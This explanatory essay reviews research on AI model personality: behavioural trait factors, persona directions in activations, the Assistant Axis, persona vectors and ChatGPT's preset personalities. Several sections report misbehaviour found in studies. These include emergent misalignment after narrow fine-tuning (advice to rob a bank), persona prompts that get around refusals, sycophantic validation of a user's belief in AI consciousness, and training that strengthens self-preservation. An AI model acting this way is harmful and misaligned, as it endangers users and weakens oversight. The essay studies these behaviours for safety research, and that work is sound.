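A model may seem to plan a lot only because most of its runs used a harness that asks for a plan. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues split each feature value into five parts:

value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the task and harness effects from all the runs and subtracted them. Suppose every model plans in 30% of its steps with one harness and 20% with another. If model A ran mostly with the first harness and model B mostly with the second, A's raw average will be higher even though they behave identically. Subtracting the harness effects removes this false difference. Without a model effect in the equation, the estimated effect of a harness that mostly runs one model would include that model's habits. They also left out harnesses that had run only one model.

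The correction assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If one harness makes Claude models plan more and GPT models plan less, some of that effect will remain in the data and look like a difference between the models.

### Three filters

A feature had to pass three tests to count as a trait of the model:

| Filter | Threshold | Features left | Range among the final 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
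| None | – | 318 | – |
| Stability within a task | 0.70 | 179 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Consistency across tasks | 0.30 | 118 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
| Share of variation between models | 0.10 | 79 | 0.10 to 0.49 |

To test stability, Zhao and colleagues randomly split each model's runs on a task into two halves and correlated the averages of the halves. Because each half has only half the data, they adjusted the correlation *r* upwards to 2*r*/(1 + *r*). An adjusted correlation of 0.70 therefore requires the halves to correlate at only 0.54.

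The study attributes the 0.70 threshold to the psychologist Jum Nunnally, as many researchers do. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) reports that Nunnally's book recommends 0.70 only for the early stages of research, 0.80 for basic research, and at least 0.90 when important decisions depend on one person's score. The lenient threshold did no harm here, because all 79 final features scored at least 0.85.

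The consistency filter tests whether the models that score high on one task also score high on others. Its threshold of 0.30 is about the highest correlation that psychologists usually find between a person's behaviour in different situations. Models can meet this standard more easily because each model's figure is an average over several runs, which removes much of the random variation. By the same-side formula used for Kolb's inventory, a correlation of 0.30 means a model above the median on one task has about a 60% chance of being above the median on another. The median correlation among the final 79 features was 0.49, which raises the chance to about two thirds.

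The last filter measures the share of a feature's variation that is between models rather than among runs by the same model. At the threshold of 0.10, 90% of the variation is among runs by the same model. The median share was 0.20 and the highest was 0.49, for use of the word "we", so all 79 features vary more among runs by the same model than between models.

A small share can still be useful, depending on what one wants to predict. If scores are normally distributed and the share is 0.10, a single run by a model one standard deviation above the average model on some feature will outscore a single run by a model one standard deviation below it about 68% of the time. With a share of 0.20, this rises to 76%. Averages over many runs are much more dependable. At a share of 0.10, the average of 81 independent runs has a reliability of 0.9, and Zhao and colleagues had about 350 runs per model.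 Their scores can therefore describe a model's overall tendencies fairly precisely, but are a poor guide to what an agent will do on its next task.

### From 79 features to six factors

Many of the 79 features overlap. For example, a model that often plans after evaluating its work also tends to plan after making a decision. To summarise the features, Zhao and colleagues ran one factor analysis on the 31 remaining action features and another on the 48 language features, using each model's average scores.

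Zhao and colleagues chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which compares the real data with random data of the same size. Random features correlate a little by chance, so even random data will seem to contain factors. With 31 unrelated features and about 80 models, the largest such factor would typically account for roughly 8% of the variation. The researchers generated 500 random data sets and kept a factor only if it was larger than the corresponding factor in 95% of them. An older rule, which keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than a single feature does, would keep about a dozen factors in random data of this size.

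Two action factors passed parallel analysis and accounted for 78% of the variation between models in the action features. Four language factors accounted for 71% of the variation in the language features. These percentages are high partly because some features contain others. "Function words", for instance, include articles, pronouns and auxiliary verbs, which are also separate features. The random data used in parallel analysis have no such overlap, so the test can't show whether two features go together because of how models behave or because of how LIWC-22 defines its categories.

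| Factor | What raises the score | High models | Low models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating the next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analysing each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, MiniMax M2.1 |
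| Responsible | "We", "you", "please", "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | "Let me check", "Great, I can see" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | "Not", "never", "all", "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6, MiniMax M2.1 |

Zhao and colleagues removed each of the 12 kinds of task in turn and repeated the whole procedure, including the filters, to check that no single kind had produced these factors. Planful and Deliberate reappeared almost unchanged every time. The language factors were less stable, and three to six passed the filters depending on which tasks were removed. Absolutist, the least stable, disappeared without the dialogue tasks and changed a great deal without the software engineering tasks.

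### What the names obscure

Zhao and colleagues chose the factors' names after seeing which features belonged to each, and some names suggest more than the features measure. "Responsible" is the most misleading, because it comes from counts of words such as "we", "you" and "please", which don't measure whether a model keeps its promises or avoids causing damage. A bank that chose an agent for its high responsibility score would get one that writes politely and collaboratively.

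"Talkative" measures the form of an agent's sentences, so an agent that writes pages of terse notes can score lower than one that writes a single complete sentence. "Planful" measures how often an agent states a plan. GPT-5.1 scores lowest, but in one example it planned at the start and then ran long batches of commands, which is also a way of following a plan.

Nearly all the OpenAI models scored below average on Planful. Some companies don't release their models' full reasoning, so a low score may partly reflect plans that are missing from the records. This probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning anyone can read, also scored very low.

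Four of the factors resemble Big Five traits, and Zhao and colleagues compared the factors with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. Energetic correlated at only 0.07 with self-reported extraversion, and Planful at 0.12 with conscientiousness. Responsible correlated at −0.20 with agreeableness, where one would expect a positive correlation. Across all 30 pairs of factor and trait, the correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Judging by the p-values, the comparison included about 65 models, too few to rule out a modest relationship for any one pair.

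These results fit the earlier evidence that self-reports are a poor guide to models' behaviour, but the factors' loose names make the results harder to interpret. A model could accurately describe itself as agreeable and still rarely write "please" while fixing a program. The correlations show only that neither measure can replace the other, not that the self-reports are false.

### Drift across model generations

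Newer models tended to score higher on Planful (correlation with release date 0.42) and lower on Deliberate (−0.24), Talkative (−0.36), Energetic (−0.53) and Responsible (−0.68). Absolutist showed no clear trend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that companies now train models for agent work in a way that rewards brief, planned execution over conversation. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

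They also conclude that planning "directly aids task success", because Planful correlated with success at 0.38. The correlation does not establish this. Newer models both plan more and succeed more, possibly for unrelated reasons. The comparison also used raw success rates, although the models had attempted different tasks.

A developer's name therefore doesn't reliably predict how its models behave. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored −2.65 and −1.62 on Planful, where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.86. Even a model's own name may not reliably predict its behaviour. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The June version scored 4.33 on Responsible, the highest of any model, and the October version scored 1.67. On Planful, the June version scored 0.97 and the October version scored −0.96.

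Other studies have also found changes between releases, at different speeds for different developers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared 40 personality traits across releases of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Averaged over the traits, the largest difference between releases was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Gemini and Claude, even though the ChatGPT releases were closer together in time. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) found that GPT-4 became worse at following instructions between March and June 2023, which partly explained its lower performance on some tasks.

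Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends running a null test before comparing model versions. The test compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so a change between versions is meaningful only if it is larger.

Zhao and colleagues report no null test of their factor scores, but their published scores may amount to one. They list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with its release date in the name and once without. If both entries are the same model, as the names suggest, the scores should match. On five of the factors they differ by 0.32 to 0.70 standard deviations. The average is 0.54, about half the difference one would expect between two models chosen at random. On the sixth factor, Absolutist, the scores are 2.38 and −0.66. The two sets of runs may have used different settings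 or harnesses, and one pair is very little evidence. Still, it suggests that differences of half a standard deviation deserve little weight, and that Absolutist may not be a stable trait. The changes in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in OpenAI's planning are much larger than half a standard deviation.

Settings can hide changes in a model's behaviour as well as cause them. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by training the finished model further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, training on up to three-quarters harmful advice had no detectable effect on its behaviour compared with training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. A profile should therefore state the reasoning setting as well as the model's name and version.

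### Profiles without types

A model's scores on the six factors form a profile, which can describe an unusual model without a new name, as can the chart that replaced Sonar's job titles. The factors don't show that there are six types of model, because factor analysis would find the same factors whether the models were spread evenly along each one or clustered in a few groups.

We can turn the profiles into types by calling each score high or low, with the cut-off at zero, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible codes. The 78 models with published scores fill 35 of these codes, and 22 of those 35 have only one model. If the six scores were unrelated, the models would fill about 43 codes, so some combinations are more common than chance would produce.

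The most common code has ten members, all high on Planful and Talkative and low on the other four factors. Half of them are Qwen models and three are Claude models. Given the drift described above, recent models would also be expected to score high on Planful and low on Responsible and Energetic. The group could therefore reflect release dates and model families rather than a distinct type. Its members also differ considerably, with Planful scores from 0.53 to 1.98. The two entries for Claude Opus 4.5 have different codes because they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for three of the six factors.

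Showing that types exist would require searching directly for gaps or crowded regions among the models and comparing the result with a suitable null model. Zhao and colleagues did not attempt this. Lubke and Miller explain in *Does nature have joints worth carving?* that the result of such a search depends on the characteristics of the measures and the sample. The sample would be a problem here because 18 of the 78 models come from OpenAI and 14 from Anthropic, so a cluster could simply be a group of closely related models.

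### Factors from variants of one model

Factors can also come from altering a single model in many ways. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how strengthening one tendency in a model affects its other tendencies. They strengthened 24 tendencies, from sycophancy to caring about animals, one at a time. To do this, they instructed the model in a system prompt, showed it examples, fine-tuned it on 50 examples, or rewarded it during further training. Another AI model then rated each altered model on all 24 tendencies.

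They did this with three starting models: Qwen3.5-9B, the version of it from before assistant training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Each produced between 73 and 89 successfully altered variants. Factor analysis of 19 of the tendencies, run separately on each set, gave much the same three factors every time:

- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy.
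- Agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness.
- Honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics.

The factors matched closely between the models, scoring 0.92 or higher on an index where 1 means identical factors, compared with 0.58 for the best 5% of matches in shuffled data. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron.

The models studied here are all variants of one model, so the three factors show which tendencies shift together when someone alters that model. They don't show that models from different companies vary along the same lines. Traits that go together across individuals can work against each other within one individual. For example, skilled typists are faster and make fewer mistakes than beginners, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

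The agreement between the three models is also only partly independent. Two of them are versions of the same model, and all three were fine-tuned on the same example answers for the same set of tendencies and judged by the same AI. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that an example written to show one tendency usually shows others too. If the examples of narcissism also contain boasts about intelligence, every model trained on them will learn both.

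Still, the study gives anyone who adapts a model good reason to recheck its old description. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation. Some changes hardly depended on which tendency the researchers had chosen. For example, Qwen3.5-9B tended to drift back towards the version from before its assistant training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records could therefore change the model's profile without intending to.

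### Coherence across settings

Any summary of a model's behaviour assumes that what it does in one setting helps predict what it will do in another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that this assumption holds better for more capable models, at least for decisions under uncertainty. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 differently worded questions. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

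Suppose a model's answers suggest it believes there is a 25% chance that a patient has kidney disease. It should recommend screening if the instructions set the threshold at 20%, but not if they set it at 33.3%. It should also accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, but decline the same bet if the win is only two points.

The most capable models came close to this. One inferred number predicted most of the variation in their other answers, typically 60% to 90%. The predictions stayed accurate, at roughly 60% to 80%, for question types and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their method. Weaker models were much harder to predict in new settings, and their decisions often depended on whether the same choice was presented as a threshold, a bet or a set of costs.

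This coherence makes it more plausible that a profile measured on some tasks will hold on others. But a belief about one patient is not a lasting trait, and more coherent models don't necessarily fall into more distinct types. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, followed the instructed thresholds most closely. If other capable models do the same, they may differ less in caution when the instructions specify how cautious to be.

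Even a coherent model can reach different conclusions in separate runs. Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. The probabilities also predicted the model's decisions better when both came from the same line of reasoning, sometimes much better.

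## Many characters inside one model

The six behavioural factors describe how models differed in what they wrote and did. Researchers can also record a model's internal activity while it plays different characters. That activity might fall into separate groups, which would suggest a few types of character, or it might fill a continuous space.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes each token in stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. We can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space can correspond to a difference between two kinds of response.

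Suppose there were only two numbers, which averaged (6, 2) when a model played a consultant and (2, 5) when it played a ghost. Subtracting the ghost's average from the consultant's gives (4, −3), which has a length of 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction from ghost to consultant, (0.8, −0.6). A new response at (5, 3) has a position of 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 along this direction. The consultant's average is at 3.6 and the ghost's is at −1.4, so the new response is 72% of the way from ghost to consultant.

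Researchers can also steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes. If steering makes the model write more like a consultant, the direction affects its behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters three open models can play. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work.

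A model can play a lawyer as a human being or as an AI that knows some law. The researchers used another AI model to sort the responses into these two kinds. For each role, they then averaged the middle-layer activations separately for each kind, so every role became one or two points in the space.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which such points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. The three models needed very different numbers of these components to cover 70% of the variation between roles:

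| Model | Points | Components for 70% | Codes if each component is split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 256 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 524,288 |

These numbers are small compared with the thousands of dimensions in the activations, so Lu and colleagues can fairly call the space low-dimensional. But the components don't give a short list of types. Splitting each one in two, as the Myers-Briggs indicator does with its scales, would give Llama over half a million types and still leave out 30% of the variation.

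The first component was much the same in all three models. Roles' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' default Assistant character was 3% of the way in from the consultants' end, whereas on each of the next nine components it was at least 27% of the way in from either end. The first component therefore seems to measure how close a character is to the Assistant. For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a similar direction that they calculated more simply, by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the Assistant's average. They call this the Assistant Axis.

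The models had less in common on the other components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ranged from collective characters, such as a swarm, to individual ones, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it ranged from informal roles to systematic ones. Gemma's third component was also almost unrelated to the other models' third components. Types based on these components would therefore differ from model to model.

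The axis may exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered two models without assistant training towards the Assistant end of the axis, then asked them to continue the words "My job is to". The models described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious roles less often.

### Conversations that move a model

Lu and colleagues then measured whether the models stayed near the Assistant end during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. All three stayed close to it when helping with code or writing. They moved well away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

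The user's latest message strongly influenced where the model's next response fell on the axis. An embedding of that message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant. The model moved away when users disclosed painful feelings, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed it to describe its own experience.

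These movements could change behaviour so much that a label that was right at the start of a conversation would be wrong by the end. In one conversation, Qwen moved away from the Assistant as a simulated user became convinced that it was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first, but eventually told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, a prompt turned Qwen into a broker of illegal financial information, then a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the Assistant. It refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

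When the researchers gave a model a role and then made a harmful request, models farther from the Assistant end of the axis tended to give more harmful answers. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demons gave more harmful answers. The axis can therefore show that a model has left its usual character, but not which character it has taken on.

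To stabilise the Assistant, Lu and colleagues stopped the models' activity from moving too far from the Assistant end of the axis. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use a character to get around a model's refusals, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without the intervention, such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so at least a quarter would still have worked with it.

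Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three was a frontier model or used extended reasoning. Simulated users may not behave like real ones, and the list of roles is probably incomplete. They also call the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a straight line in activation space "likely flawed".

### Why directions cannot rule out types

Like factor analysis, principal component analysis cannot distinguish groups from a continuum, because it uses only variances and covariances. Suppose half of a model's characters were at −1 along some direction and half at +1. If they were instead spread evenly from −1.73 to +1.73, the variance would still be 1, so the analysis would produce a component of the same size, although only the first set has two types.

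A plot of the characters along each component might reveal a gap. Lu and colleagues publish several such plots but report no test for gaps. Even an obvious gap would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the list of roles. A list with plenty of consultants and ghosts but little in between would produce two groups even if the space were continuous. Any groups would need the same checks as the human personality clusters, starting with a repeat on a new list of roles.

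### Bad advice and villains

Training experiments provide stronger evidence for distinct characters. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

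To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a stock of 2.1 million. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad training, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour.

The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was usually most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed misbehaviour. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm. Some reasoning models rewarded for giving bad advice mentioned a new character in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona.

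Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters during pre-training. Training the model to give bad car advice strengthens one of these characters, because acting like that character makes such advice more likely, and the model then shows the character's other behaviour too. If this is right, the character does what a good type should, because knowing that a model has adopted it helps predict behaviour that the training didn't target.

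Models trained on different subjects misbehaved in different ways, though, and none matched the pattern produced by any one feature, so the results do not show a single bad persona that is either present or absent. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did.

The toxic persona also varied in degree. Changes in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misbehaving models from the well-behaved ones, but most of those models had trained on either all good or all bad examples, so a gap is unsurprising. In models trained on a mix, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, while measured misbehaviour was still at 0%. Misbehaviour appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The measure used a cut-off for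 what counted as misbehaviour, so it may have missed smaller changes.

A sparse autoencoder has the opposite bias to principal component analysis. It is built to describe activations in terms of separate features, so finding one for villains is only weak evidence that villains are a separate type.

Later work has complicated the explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause broad misbehaviour, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did, so the format or wording must matter as well as the content.

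*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training may also make a model's characters less varied and less distinct. In a large Qwen model, activity had fewer effective directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. On this account, the model may partly lose its ability to tell characters apart, as well as move towards a darker one.

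### Choosing between characters

The persona selection model generalises the idea that training strengthens one character over others. According to Marks and colleagues, a pre-trained model contains a probability distribution over possible characters for the Assistant, and each training example counts as evidence about which character is right.

A simplified calculation shows how this could produce a sudden change. Suppose a model starts with odds of 19 to 1 that someone who writes insecure code is careless rather than malicious. If a malicious person is twice as likely as a careless one to write each training example, every example doubles the odds of malice. After ten independent examples, the odds of malice are 1,024 to 19, a probability of 98%. The probability can take any value between 0 and 1, but the model ends up assigning nearly all of it to one character.

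The account explains some strange results well. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States had 38 states. They also report that training on insecure code does not cause broad misbehaviour if the user's prompt asks for insecure code, since writing the same code on request does not suggest malice.

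In comments on the post by Marks and colleagues, one reader objected that the account could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the model had stayed well behaved, supporters could have said that it had correctly inferred carelessness. The calculation above has the same weakness. If careless and malicious people are equally likely to write each example, the odds stay at 19 to 1 however many examples there are, and no one has measured how likely each group is to write them. Someone replied that the security flaws in the training examples were inserted for no apparent reason, which looks more like malice. That is plausible, but the reader was right that predictions made before an experiment would be much better evidence.

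Even if the account is correct, it does not justify giving each model one label. Marks and colleagues deny that the Assistant is a single, coherent character in every context. Training leaves a distribution of possible Assistants, and the conversation affects which one appears. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain.

Some of the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a maths problem and a harmful task. The model continued the message with the result that led to the maths problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model before assistant training typically produced the two results at close to equal rates. This is consistent with *ANIMASK*'s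 finding that a model's own tendencies still influence its choices when it plays someone else.

### Traits as matters of degree

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes similar changes without dividing them into characters. In two small open models, the researchers took the model's average activations when it showed a trait and subtracted the average when it did not. They did this mainly for evil, sycophancy and making things up. The result was a direction for each trait, and a response could show more or less of that trait.

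They then wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Activity along the direction, measured before the model began its response, predicted how strongly the trait would appear. When they trained a model on wrong answers to maths problems, it showed more of all three traits. Wang and colleagues might describe this as strengthening a bad character, but it can also be described as a rise in three trait scores.

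Even "evil" may combine several narrower traits. Marks and colleagues note that the "evil" direction can be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

If training selects a distinct character, that character's traits should appear together in roughly fixed proportions, whereas if traits are separate scales, the right training should be able to raise one without the others. The OpenAI results fall somewhere between the two, because many kinds of misbehaviour increased together, but the mixture depended on the training data.

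### From internal traits to behaviour

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tested whether internal traits affect what a model does across situations. They looked for the Big Five personality traits inside one model with 8 billion weights. For each trait, they generated 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation. For example, after a friend's break-up, an agreeable person offers warm support, while a less agreeable one focuses on practical matters.

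They searched for sparse features that were active more often for one reaction than the other, then selected features that also changed the model's answers when they steered it. They tested one feature per trait on a new set of situations in which a user wanted advice. These are the shares of answers in which the model chose the high-trait advice:

| Trait | Steered down | Normal | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
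| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

All five traits moved in the expected direction, though openness barely changed. The model also kept giving usable answers, so the changes were not just a result of damaging it. But the figures are averages over many situations, so the rise of 21 percentage points in extraversion could mean a small shift in every situation or a complete reversal in about a fifth of them. Only a small shift in every situation would look much like a stable trait.

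Zhang and colleagues also steered the model on tests of social abilities and found gains and losses that they consider similar to those in people. For example, raising neuroticism lowered scores for trust and for managing responsibilities. This evidence is weaker. Artistic skill scores rose with extraversion, but the rise is consistent with two more correct answers on a 13-question test. Four other abilities have the same scores, to four decimal places, in the extraversion and neuroticism experiments. Steering two different features would hardly ever produce identical scores, so some of the figures may be copying errors.

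A feature can also track a trait without controlling it. One feature was active for 88% of conscientious reactions and only 10% of their opposites, but steering with it made almost no difference to what the model wrote. Directions based on a difference between averages, much like Anthropic's persona vectors, sometimes failed too. Steering along them in either direction lowered both conscientiousness and extraversion, though weaker steering might have worked better.

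Steering shows what happens when researchers change a feature, but monitoring a deployed model requires predicting behaviour from unaltered activity. Anthropic's tests with graded prompts and Lu and colleagues' test with harmful requests are closer to that task. Anthropic wrote many of its prompts to bring out the trait in question, which makes prediction easier than in ordinary use. In Lu and colleagues' test, even the strongest correlation, 0.52, left 73% of the variation in harmful answers unexplained.

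## Choosing an AI persona or model to suit a user or task

Most people who want a chatbot to behave differently choose an option from a menu, if there is one. They will never see the model's activations, so they hope the option's name describes how the chatbot will behave. Even arbitrary names could be useful if people who used them to choose got better results.

### ChatGPT's named personalities

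In September 2026, ChatGPT users could keep the default style or choose one of six personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says these change the style and tone of answers, but not what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules. Because OpenAI designed these personalities as types, the only thing to test is whether ChatGPT's behaviour matches the label.

The preset personalities are characters rather than separate models, and they work at least partly through instructions. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* explains how developers can get a similar effect by describing a personality in the system prompt. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the system prompt for an earlier preset, Nerdy, included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

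OpenAI's sample answers suggest that the label mostly changes the wording, as intended. All seven answers to whether ants farm fungi amount to yes, though some contain more jokes. The substance varies a little on vaguer questions. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the Efficient preset answers "possible but limited" and the Candid one answers "not really". But OpenAI chose which answers to publish and gave only one per preset for each question, and two answers from the same preset might differ as much.

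Several things can weaken the label's effect. If a user asks for code or an email, ChatGPT is supposed to follow the request and its context, not necessarily the chosen personality. A saved memory that the user prefers serious answers can override Quirky. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that users can also adjust warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji separately from the personality. With these settings, which are closer to traits than types, two people who both choose Friendly may get rather different assistants.

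ChatGPT's Nerdy preset shows that a behaviour can be closely tied to a persona label and still appear without it. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that Nerdy later accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Relative to traffic, goblin mentions were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it, so the label strongly predicted this habit. But a third of the mentions came from users who had not chosen Nerdy.

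OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that score highly. One scoring signal had favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. The rewards applied only to Nerdy, but the habit spread to other answers, possibly because later training reused some of the rewarded text. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 never had the preset but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. Removing a persona from the menu may leave some of its behaviour in the model.

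### The personality-pairing experiment

Choosing a personality preset for each user is justified only if different users do best with different presets. A preset can behave as its name suggests and still be no better for one user than another. Experiments on learning styles rarely found that different learners did best with different teaching methods.

*Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that paired people with AI agents. Each of 1,258 Americans took a ten-question Big Five test, then spent 40 minutes making adverts for a real think tank with a GPT-4o agent. The agent's prompt set each of the five traits to high or low, independently and at random, giving 32 possible personalities. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advert.

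The pairs produced 7,266 adverts. Other people used seven-point scales to rate the text, the image and how likely they were to click. The paper gives the number of raters as 1,995 in some places and 1,198 in another. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, where they received nearly five million impressions.

Five human traits and five AI traits make 25 pairings to test for every outcome. If none had any effect, at least one would probably still look significant at the usual 5% level, so Ju and Aral corrected for the number of tests. These are the pairings that remained significant for overall advert quality and for clicks on X:

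| Person high in | AI high in | Result | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Lower quality | Below 0.001 |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Lower quality | 0.01 |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Lower quality | 0.049 |
| Neuroticism | Neuroticism | More clicks per view | 0.036 |

The title says that pairing improves collaboration, yet all three results for overall quality are negative. This conflict is less serious than it seems because each AI was either high or low on a trait, so if extraverts do relatively badly with a highly conscientious AI, they do relatively well with a less conscientious one.

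Whether the results include a crossover is harder to say. Each one is an interaction, which, as in School 2, need not be a crossover. For text quality, for example, Ju and Aral found that conscientious AI did worse on average, but that this changed in its favour as people became more conscientious themselves. If *H* is a person's conscientiousness in standard deviations from the mean, and the person is average on the other traits, the effect of a conscientious AI is

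effect = *c* + *dH*,

where *c* is negative and *d* is positive. A conscientious AI is the better choice only for people whose *H* is above −*c*/*d*. Suppose *c* is −0.10. If *d* is 0.05, the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, and only about 2% of people should get the conscientious AI. If *d* is 0.20, the threshold is half a standard deviation, and about 31% should. Either value of *d* could be statistically significant in a large enough experiment, but with the first, a company might as well give everyone the less conscientious AI.

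A significant interaction is therefore not enough to support the advice in MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), a press release that lists the "most effective" pairings. The release also reports that better text raised click-through rates by about 7% and cut the cost of each click by about 30 cents. Neither figure measures the benefit of choosing the right AI personality, and the paper itself attributes the higher click-through rate to better images rather than better text.

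The pairings do not follow a simple rule. Ju and Aral conclude that people and AI work better together when their traits differ, but two of the three best pairings in the press release match extraverts with extraverted AI and conscientious people with conscientious AI. The only pairing that increased clicks also matched people and AI with the same trait, neuroticism.

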